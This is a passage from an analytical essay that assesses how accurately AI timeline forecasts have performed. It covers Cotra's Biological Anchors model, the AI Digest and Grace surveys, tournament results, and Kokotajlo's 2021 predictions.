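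The feedback loop is a structural change, because no value in Cotra's equations could have represented it. But it can't explain much of her error so far. Alexander judged that this kind of self-improvement had barely begun to have effects as of February 2026. Davidson had also expected investors to "wake up" to AI only around 2034. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten already described that date as far too late.

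### How large the error was

Alexander's retrospective compares the forecast growth rates with later figures from Epoch AI, which he took from John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was 3.0.

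Growth rates multiply, so dividing up the gap requires logarithms. The actual rate was 2.97 times the forecast rate (10.7/3.6), and the algorithmic rate was 2.31 times its forecast (3.0/1.3). Since ln 2.31 is 0.84 and ln 2.97 is 1.09, algorithms account for about 77% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from physical computation, which grew 3.6-fold a year where the forecast implies about 2.8. Part of that difference arose because the forecast had no term for longer training runs.

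With compounding, the difference in growth rates moves the date by about ten years. At 3.6-fold growth a year, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes 12/log10(3.6), or 21.6 years. Counting from the start of 2020, it would be complete in the second half of 2041. At 10.7-fold growth a year, it takes 11.7 years and would be complete in the second half of 2031.

Even the slow rate gives a date ten years before Cotra's median. She expected spending, prices and algorithmic progress to level off as they approached their limits. An explanation of the error based only on annual rates therefore leaves out the effect of this expected slowdown.

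Crox instead puts growth at 2.5-fold in the forecast and about 12-fold in reality. His forecast figure comes from the original settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which physical computation grows about 1.9-fold a year and algorithms improve about 1.2-fold. Together these make roughly 2.4-fold, before a small allowance for better hardware. Alexander's 3.6 covers Cotra and Davidson together and implies faster growth in physical computation. He gives the same number for the actual growth of physical computation, so he may have copied it from the wrong row.

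The actual figures differ for a simpler reason. Crox multiplies Epoch's estimate of four- to fivefold growth in physical computation by threefold progress in algorithms. Alexander's table calculates physical growth from its components, which don't quite multiply to the total. Crox notes, for example, that 2.6-fold growth in spending and a 35% annual gain in hardware efficiency multiply to only about 3.5-fold growth, compared with the 4.6-fold growth Epoch reports overall.

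The choice affects the diagnosis because, on Crox's figures, algorithms account for only a little over half of the gap, and physical computation grew about twice as fast each year as Davidson's settings implied. Alexander's praise for both forecasters' figures on spending and the price of computation therefore looks too generous, at least for Davidson's interactive model.

### Why one study misled

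Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six published systems and stopped each when it matched the 2012 performance of a network called AlexNet. They found that the computation needed had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three and a half years depending on the anchor, or a 1.2- to 1.4-fold improvement each year.

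She did so because many researchers could work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Paul Christiano, who advised her, had also read an older survey of six fields as showing slightly slower progress, with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

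Measured in logarithms, about 70% of the algorithmic error comes from the gap between Hernandez and Brown's image-classifier rate of 1.7 and the later estimate of 3.0, and about 30% comes from Cotra's decision to use a lower rate than theirs. If she had used their rate unchanged, the simple constant-rate calculation would have given about 2038 instead of 2041.

Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task by then and researchers had already found most of the ways to reduce the compute it required, while frontier tasks still had a lot of room for improvement. He cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress varied about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. So Cotra was right that one narrow task might not represent the whole field, but she corrected for it in the wrong direction. Hernandez and Brown themselves had found faster gains for some systems that use the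 Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

The later figure of 3.0 is also an estimate rather than a direct observation. The study of language models from 2012 to 2023, discussed by commenters on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, put the doubling time at 8.4 months. That implies 2.7-fold progress a year, and the study's confidence interval implies a range from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. With physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year, combined growth would cross twelve orders of magnitude in about 2035 at the low end of that range and about 2029 at the high end.

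Estimates from other methods differ by more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the least computation needed to match an earlier model's ability halves about every two months. Hernandez and Brown also measured the computation needed to match an old system, so their method alone can't explain why their rate was so low.

The gains from individual inventions combine to much less than threefold progress each year would produce. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits one important change, using only part of a network for each word, with a two- or threefold gain. It credits five other well-known improvements with less than 1.5-fold together, and allows another twofold for tricks that earlier researchers overlooked. Multiplied together, these gains come to at most about ninefold, while threefold progress each year would give 243-fold in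 five years. The missing progress could lie elsewhere, for example in handling longer texts. Some improvements may also help only in very large models, in which case algorithms and physical computation aren't separate factors, and changing the growth rate wouldn't fix a model that treats them as separate.

### Correcting the growth rates

Alexander says that Biological Anchors would still have looked prescient six years later if it had used the right growth rates for computation and algorithms, and that correcting the rate for algorithms alone would have brought it very close. He supports this with Crox's recalculation, which puts AGI around 2030, but Crox changed more than the growth rates.

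| What Crox changed in Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2040 |
| Growth of computation and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Current ability of AI to automate research | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The starting date is 2040 because Crox used the interactive model instead of Davidson's median, which is 2043. The new growth rates move the date five or six years earlier. The estimate of how much AI research existing systems could automate moves it earlier by at least as much, but it does so by changing how much computation is required, not how fast the supply grows.

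Crox guessed that the best systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks (plausible range 1% to 10%). He combined this with Davidson's central estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Together, these lowered the estimated requirement for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32.

Crox had some evidence for this. In METR's tests on research-engineering tasks, for example, late-2024 systems scored about as well as people given four hours. But he concedes that the percentage is hard to support with data, and the six orders of magnitude are Davidson's judgement. In Crox's conservative scenario, current systems automate 1% of tasks and the gap is eight orders of magnitude, which puts the requirement back at 10^35. His widely quoted date of 2030 is the mean across scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035, and most of them also assume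 that growth will slow.

Cotra's own model is even harder to correct by changing only the growth rate. Under the medium-horizon anchor, better algorithms could reduce the requirement a thousandfold at most. At threefold progress a year, they would reach that limit in a little over six years. The rough sum above already includes the full thousandfold reduction by 2051, so faster algorithmic progress doesn't change the date. Cotra's limits take effect gradually, so a faster rate would bring her date forward somewhat, but a modeller would also have to raise the limit to reach the early 2030s.

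Kokotajlo's experience supports Alexander's view that the model's structure could produce an early date. He remembers going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, replacing each value with one he found more plausible, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why forecasters shouldn't admit that their intuition comes first if the same method can give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions, although he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

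### One bad value, or a bad method?

Nobody has yet observed the event Cotra forecast, so when Alexander calls her median date about twenty years too late, he is comparing it with newer forecasts. Her growth rates can be checked against what companies have since spent and the computers they have built, and she was clearly wrong about how fast effective compute would grow. We still don't know whether 10^35 operations was a good estimate of the requirement.

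Alexander thinks the framework held up well. Developers did improve AI largely by using more computation, and effective compute has remained a useful measure of their progress. The extreme anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium horizon hardly changes the forecast date. He grants that this could be by design or by luck.

An opponent of this verdict answers that a forecast should be judged by its final accuracy, and that Cotra's anchors never had any connection with reality. Multiplying several rough guesses can give a decent answer when each is off by a factor of two, since some errors will be high and others low, but not when a guess has nothing to do with the question. On this view, the computing power of ancient worms is irrelevant to training an AI system, and Cotra's willingness to include it is a reason to distrust her other anchors. Even if the errors from irrelevant anchors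 cancelled out, that would be no reason to trust the forecast.

The comparison is unfair to the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra based on the brain and on measured relationships between network size and training data. She gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight, mainly as a conservative possibility. But the critic is right that it proves little if the extreme anchors cancel out. Even if removing them barely moves the median, the medium-horizon estimate still needs its own support.

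Alexander also says that the differences between the horizon anchors matter little when there are twelve orders of magnitude to cross. But the short and long versions are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take nearly 13 years to cross at the forecast growth rate and about seven years at the later rate.

He treats METR's results as ruling out the version with a horizon of seconds, because systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and haven't transformed the world. But METR measures the length of the tasks that systems can finish, while Cotra's H measures how long trainers wait for feedback. She allowed that skills learned with quick feedback might carry over to longer work. Systems that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people hours, which is some evidence that such skills do carry over. Besides using growth rates that were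 too low, she may therefore have set her median requirement too high.

David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), found a problem in how Cotra estimated how much less efficient AI would be than the brain. She relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These have little to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, yet her model starts counting algorithmic progress from 2020. At her assumed 1.3-fold annual improvement, twenty years of progress amounts to 2.3 orders of magnitude, which might fall within the general uncertainty. At the corrected threefold rate, it amounts to 9.5 orders of magnitude, which makes the problem much more serious.

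Some critics suspect that Cotra's institution influenced her forecast. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely determined the conclusion, so if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted other parts of the model to compensate. Alexander replied that she had little choice about that figure because she was relying on the only suitable study, and that even rounding its rate up would have left her date far too late. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she made about five changes to the model, none of which simply raised the algorithmic rate. She therefore had other reasonable ways to reach an earlier date, which means that pressure could have affected the result but doesn't show that it did.

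Cotra had never claimed much precision. When she released the work, she said in *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had concentrated on the high-level structure and that many inputs weren't pinned down. Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, defended the method in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Used to set bounds, the method could persuade a sceptic that transformative AI this century was plausible, which is much easier than choosing between 2030 and 2050.

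### Reasoning models and Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay. He distrusted the anchors, and he expected a new way of building AI to make calculations about existing methods irrelevant. Similarly, more money would not have enabled an engineer in 1900 to build a working aeroplane, though it was easy by 1920. Yudkowsky offered few dates of his own, but Astral Codex Ten mentions a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

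Yudkowsky argued for an earlier date because either existing methods would succeed sooner than Cotra thought, or they would be slow and researchers would find better ones in the meantime. Alexander says Yudkowsky was right that the date should be earlier, because the first possibility seems to be coming true. He says no new paradigm has appeared. He calls the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 a "kink" and thinks it was too small to matter much on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

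The critic who rejected the anchors also disagrees about this. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly a hundred times as much training computation as the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Yet AI progress accelerated, because developers had learned to improve answers by letting a model work longer on each problem. The critic considers this exactly the kind of discovery Yudkowsky had in mind, because it changed the relationship between training computation and capability that was central to Cotra's forecast.

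Another participant in the debate thinks the gain was valuable but limited. It gave developers perhaps two years of progress almost free, but running a model for a long time on each problem soon costs more than hiring a person. Early growth in reinforcement learning on language models was also unusually easy, because it started from almost nothing.

Reasoning models are unlikely to be the main explanation for Cotra's error because they came too late. The study that found 2.7-fold annual progress in language models used data only up to 2023, before the first reasoning model, and algorithms were already improving about twice as fast as she had assumed. Reasoning models may explain why progress accelerated again in 2024.

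Reasoning models reveal a gap in Cotra's model. Her requirement is an amount of training computation, with no separate term for the computation a system uses on each problem after training. A modeller could count the benefit of that later computation as better algorithms, but its size depends on how long the system runs. The omission is a structural error in the sense used here, though reasoning models are a smaller change than the one Yudkowsky described. They are still large neural networks that developers first train to predict text, and more training computation still helps. A new paradigm would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant only if it broke the link between training computation and capability.

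### Too narrow a range

Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the one Alexander regards as the current median. About two years after she published the model, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had called it overconfident. He said it should have used distributions that change over time, instead of single fixed values, for important quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Nostalgebraist had also criticised the algorithmic forecast in passing, noting that all of it relied on one paper about image classifiers.

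Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis using distributions could have shown how much depended on this rate, and would have left more room for early dates. The published halving times that Cotra cites for algorithms run from 13 to 36 months. If physical computation grows 2.8-fold a year, as Alexander's forecast figures imply, combined growth reaches twelve orders of magnitude in about 2042 at the slow end of that range and about 2037 at the fast end. A distribution confined to that evidence would have left somewhat more room, but would still have missed the early 2030s. To include them, Cotra would have had to give weight to the faster gains that Hernandez and Brown reported for Transformers in the same paper.

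## How surveys and forecasting tournaments compared with events

Cotra forecast one distant event. Organisers of surveys and tournaments ask many people the same questions, often about events only a year or two away, so their results give a better idea of how accurate forecasters usually are. These results are less useful for comparing forecasting methods, because most participants submit a number without explaining how they reached it.

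### The 2025 AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the following year. It received 421 responses, mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI later analysed the responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About three-quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

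The table compares their median forecasts with the results. The last column covers the 110 to 150 people per question who also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: problems from real software projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
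| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers and technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

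The benchmark forecasts were generally good, and their ranges were about the right width, but the median for Cybench was 20 points too low. The revenue forecasts were much worse. Their median was barely half the true figure, even though few groups expected faster AI progress than these forecasters did.

Some of the accuracy was luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The combined median of 40% was between the two. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution, the result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but nobody had tested them.

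Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models in each of four areas. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, before anyone could settle that question. The three medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

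But Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, had expected to leave the weapons question unresolved too, because OpenAI had changed its definition of the category. There are so few questions that excluding this one improves the score to 0.14, enough to change whether the forecasters look skilled.

### How respondents reached their numbers

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Many stressed how hard the tasks were rather than extending the benchmark's past scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models could carry out dangerous attacks. This causal argument turned out to be wrong. The organisers had also given everyone an outdated starting value of 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62%, a gain of 27 points.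 The same gain from 45% would have given 72%, so the outdated figure may account for half of the miss.

Some people forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified by extending a trend. They expected close to 90%, arguing that scores usually approach the ceiling quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve. Some started from o3's reported 72%, which Binksmith and colleagues excluded because it counted the best of five attempts. Others reasoned from causes, saying that coding suits reasoning models and that companies work hard on this test. Both kinds of argument supported high forecasts, so the result doesn't show which kind is more reliable.

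The survey's best evidence for trend-based forecasting comes from RE-Bench. People who predicted a score between 0.9 and 1.2, a range that contains the result, tended to rely more on past rates of improvement. Those who predicted higher scores argued that the tasks give quick feedback and that companies would train for them. Some predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks. Those who relied on trends still disagreed because they extrapolated from different data.

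Forecasts based on past growth underestimated revenue. Many respondents assumed that it would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew 4.8-fold. Their starting value was also too low, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but even tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Some respondents might have forecast total revenue for the year instead of the annualised rate at its end, but only two of the 33 written explanations clearly show this.

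Some respondents expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, reasoning that AI would take jobs and alarm people about safety. Hardly any of that concern had appeared by December. Most of the other respondents probably just chose a round number such as 1% or 2%.

### Different timelines, similar scores

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the early group had a mean score of −0.014 and the late group had a mean of +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur 39% of the time.

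The early group tended to predict higher benchmark scores than other forecasters, which made its forecasts more accurate on Cybench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

Respondents who expected a later date forecast the benchmarks just as well as the others, so accuracy on benchmarks does little to support the median date of 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests, as a naive reading of the results, that the world is roughly on track for 2030 because the respondents were about right on benchmarks. Forecasters' dates can also differ for reasons other than their benchmark forecasts. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, whose timelines are decades longer, disagree largely about whether high scores mean that AI is close to replacing workers.

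Some people with an explicit model of fast progress did very well. Three AI Futures Project employees who chose to share their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and Cotra came third. Employees with lower ranks may have chosen not to be named. The three did worst on questions about SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they had expected too much progress.

### Right about the pace, less so about the tasks

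Forecasts over several years are a harder test. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and winning the World Series of Poker. The researchers gave dates by which they thought AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each one. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached 10 of the milestones by February 2023, while the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

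So the researchers judged the general pace well but were only moderately good at telling which milestones would come first. Levermore rounded their probabilities to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downwards. AI had reached half of the eight milestones with a probability of 50% or more, and a quarter of the other 24. But someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22. The rounding and the need to rule on vague milestones probably made the researchers' forecasts somewhat less accurate. In the version that Rethink Priorities published, the score had been 0.19 until Levermore changed his mind about two of the milestones.

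Grace repeated the survey in 2022, with the same questions and mostly new respondents. This time the forecasts were far too slow. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that nine milestones came earlier than the median date and none came late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, but the researchers' median date was 2027.

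Grace had kept such questions so that the two surveys would match, and respondents may have assumed they had misunderstood them. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached when it came out three months after the survey. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that respondents say a moderately hard task is five to ten years away regardless of whether they are asked in 2016 or 2022. Forecast dates moved later by a median of three years between the surveys, compared with six years if respondents had only followed this habit and zero if they had kept to their original dates. If he is right, the 2016 survey's success was partly luck, because the interval respondents usually give happened to be about right.

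The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Researchers gave a median of ten years when asked how long it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of composing a top-forty song, but they gave a probability of only 27.5% when asked how likely it was to do so within ten years. Many of them probably didn't have a trend or a model in mind.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 15 of the 32 milestones an even chance of being reached by 2026. A new count would therefore be much more informative than either of these tallies, which were both made soon after ChatGPT's release.

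### Which way the forecasts missed

Forecasters have overestimated some AI-related trends. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined a Metaculus tournament on AI progress in which 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Participants had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole leaned neither high nor low. Some of the overestimated quantities are weak indicators of AI progress, such as the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations.

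The tournament's combined forecasts were only slightly better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. They were no worse on questions that resolved in about two years than on those that resolved within one.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group ran a contest to forecast results on four benchmarks for each of the next four summers. *AI forecasting one year in* reports that two of the first four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. One was the best system's score of 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Steinhardt's own predictions were worse. He made new ones in 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* reports that this time he overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, by a larger margin. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Forecasters on another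 platform, Hypermind, did notably worse on MMLU despite having an extra month of information.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 produced larger misses. In it, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts worked in teams for four months and had to write down their reasons (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gives the probabilities they had assigned to AI developments that later occurred.

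| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Result reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four mistakes are related, since a model that improves at mathematics usually improves at exams too. Even so, the experts clearly did better than the superforecasters on AI. Over all 38 questions with known answers, including some on climate technology and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. As in the AI Digest survey, short-term accuracy had little connection with long-term views. Participants' scores had no detectable relation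 to how likely they thought catastrophe was by 2100.

The Institute's current panel of experts and superforecasters has also underestimated the pace of progress. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had together solved three, with none solving more than one. A score of 14% amounts to about two problems, so the forecast for 2026 was too low by about three, a smaller miss than the percentages make it seem.

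In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, when the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median will be too low if METR measures a time horizon more than 18 minutes longer than that by the end of December.

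Those medians nearly match an extension of METR's long-run trend. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.5 in December means doubling about every seven months. At the faster pace METR had measured since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, the horizon would reach 5.8 hours by December. But the same experts gave an 8-hour horizon at 80% reliability only an even chance of arriving by 2030, while even the slower long-run trend, starting from 1.5 hours, would reach that level in September 2027. Either they expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they were not extending a trend.

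### Whether trends beat models

The XPT comes closest to testing this. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

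This result supports trend-based forecasting, but only to a limited extent for AI. The comparison covers all 38 questions, and the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for scores on MATH. The rules were also compared with people, whose forecasts could have come from trends, models or instinct, so the result does not show that the rules would beat explicit models.

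The tournament also shows why it is hard to grade a model separately from the person using it, because the forecast depends on the inputs that person chooses. Hadshar reports that when the Institute replaced some of Cotra's values with the superforecasters' answers but kept her estimate of the computation required, the model's median date for transformative AI was around 2080. Cotra's own revised median was 2040, and Kokotajlo's version gave about 2030.

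Forecasters also mix the two methods. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* began with METR's trend, which implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and then raised its median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up.

None of the other surveys shows whether trend-based or model-based forecasting is more accurate. Only a small minority of the AI Digest respondents explained their reasoning, and for them extending a trend worked on RE-Bench but failed on revenue. The 2016 researchers were forecasting years ahead and the AI Digest respondents only one year ahead, when most trends have had little time to change. To compare the methods fairly, an organiser would need to collect a trend-based and a model-based forecast for the same question on the same day and record the method used for each.

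### What to do after repeated surprise

Even without such a test, forecasters have to decide how to react when benchmarks keep improving faster than they expected. In the comments on *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland's review of his forecasts from 2020 to 2022, a reader argued that if forecasts keep turning out too slow, human-level AI will probably also come sooner than forecasters expect. The reader also argued that if detailed pictures of AI keep proving wrong, forecasters should rely more on general rates of technological progress, such as how long past technical challenges took to solve.

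The two conclusions can conflict. The reader thought general rates alone would give a median of about 35 years, which should then be shortened somewhat because machine learning was moving quickly. Lifland's median was 28 years away, so switching to general rates without that adjustment would have moved his forecast later, even though the errors were a reason to move it earlier.

Lifland replied that a few surprises shouldn't count for too much, since an earlier analysis of Metaculus questions had found weak evidence that forecasters expected more AI progress than occurred. For his own forecast, he had started from Cotra's model and moved the date later, partly because he worried about data shortages. The MATH result was one reason he had already moved it earlier again.

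The main reply to the argument for general rates is that a forecaster who knows a model runs slow can adjust it and keep what it gets right. The AI Futures Project did so in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after coding agents improved faster than it had expected. It changed its estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizons, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AI needs to fully automate coding, from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, this change alone brings his date forward by about six months. METR's measurements can show whether the new doubling time is right. The one-year requirement came from his impression of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and is much harder to check.

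Correction works best when the errors are consistent. If a model's benchmark forecasts are always 20 points too low, it probably has a parameter error, and adding 20 points will help. If its forecasts are too low on some questions and too high on others, no single adjustment will fix them, and the case for using general rates instead is stronger. The errors so far have been partly consistent. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, but the Metaculus participants overestimated growth in computing power, and the AI Digest respondents underestimated growth in revenue and overestimated growth in public concern. Moving every forecast earlier would have made the ones for computing power and public concern worse.

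Forecasters can also overreact. According to Alexander, Metaculus users moved their date for general AI about 20 years earlier after GPT-3, moved it back 15 years later for no clear reason, and then in 2022 moved it earlier than ever after papers that mostly confirmed what was already known. Steinhardt first underestimated scores on MATH, then overestimated them. The AI Digest respondents who had seen o3's result overestimated the FrontierMath score, but their median was still about 20 points closer to the actual score than the median of those who answered before that result.

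## Predicting the event and predicting its cause

Most of the survey respondents gave a number without a reason, so nobody can tell how they expected the progress to happen. When a forecaster also describes a mechanism, critics can check separately whether the event happened and whether the mechanism was right. The table has one AI forecast for each combination of these results.

| | Cause right | Cause wrong |
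|---|---|---|
| Event right | Kokotajlo: AI improves in 2025, largely because models run longer before they answer | Kokotajlo: useful AI assistants arrive by 2026, because developers train language models on games |
| Event wrong | Cotra: effective compute grows about 3.6-fold a year, because of higher spending, cheaper computation and better algorithms | Kokotajlo: the internet splits into separate territories by 2026, because AI makes censorship and propaganda more effective |

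Cotra forecast a growth rate rather than a single event. Her rate was wrong, since effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year on Alexander's figures, but it grew mostly for the reasons she gave. An error like hers is easy to find because the number is plainly wrong. It is harder to notice when a forecast comes true for the wrong reason, because few people then check the reason.

The other three forecasts are from *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo's August 2021 essay. He expected that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about making them "run longer" before answering. Reasoning models do run longer before answering, although people disagree about how much they differ from earlier methods.

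### From Diplomacy to assistants

Kokotajlo described 2022, then described 2023 as if his account of 2022 had come true, and so on. He thought the real world would soon diverge from the story.

In his version of 2025, developers build a "bureaucracy", his term for a system of several AI components that pass work to each other. One component is a huge model trained on text and images. They train the whole system by trial and reward to play Diplomacy, and they build a website where it plays many games against people, so that it doesn't just learn to beat other AIs. The assistants of 2026 come from training bigger models on more games.

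Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy at a high human level in 2022, three years earlier than in Kokotajlo's story, but AI assistants did not develop from that work. Kokotajlo had imagined one giant model, but Meta combined many small, specialised ones. He commented soon afterwards that it had happened "in a less generalizeable way than I expected". He also told Collier that Cicero was "kind of cheating", because its opponents didn't know they were playing an AI and might otherwise have tricked it.

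Kokotajlo explained to Collier why he had expected developers to use games instead of the coding, mathematics and web research they actually used. He had seen two lines of research, game-playing programs and language models, and had imagined too literally that developers would combine them by making language models play games. In February 2025, when a reader asked what he would change in his forecasts for 2025 and 2026, his main answer was already to put less emphasis on video games.

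The mistake about games affected other predictions. Kokotajlo also expected assistants that would play video games with their users and chat about them. It hadn't occurred to him that following a game is expensive because a model must process many images, or that a company would earn little extra by offering this. He told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math" on the business side.

### Chips and propaganda

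For 2024, Kokotajlo described a "full-on chip battle" between the United States and China, with export controls and tariffs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* counts this as a miss on timing because the United States restricted chip exports in late 2022. But Kokotajlo wrote only that the battle was under way in 2024, which was true. The forecast is two years late only if a grader reads 2024 as the battle's starting date. The table omits this forecast because he gave no reason for the battle.

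He did give a detailed causal account of propaganda. Governments, companies and political campaigns would train models on people's reactions, rewarding content that moved their opinions in the desired direction. Platforms would use similar systems to censor. Because these systems are expensive to build, smaller groups would use the big companies' systems and accept their slant. By 2026 most people would spend their time online in one of a few territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party or Putin.

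Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". He usually says governments and companies were slower to use the technology for such purposes than he had feared, but he now doubts that explanation. He also thinks he extended a political trend too far. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be moderating content in favour of the left, and he expected them to do so more effectively with AI until the right broke away to build its own platforms. Instead, companies lost interest in such moderation, and some began supporting Donald Trump. Elon Musk bought Twitter, and many of its left-wing users stayed.

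Some people did separate by politics, onto platforms such as Truth Social and Bluesky, but Kokotajlo conceded that this "didn't need the technological push". So even if people had separated much further, he would probably have been wrong about the cause. The propaganda's effect is harder to judge, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. Kokotajlo thinks it could be negligible or as large as he predicted.

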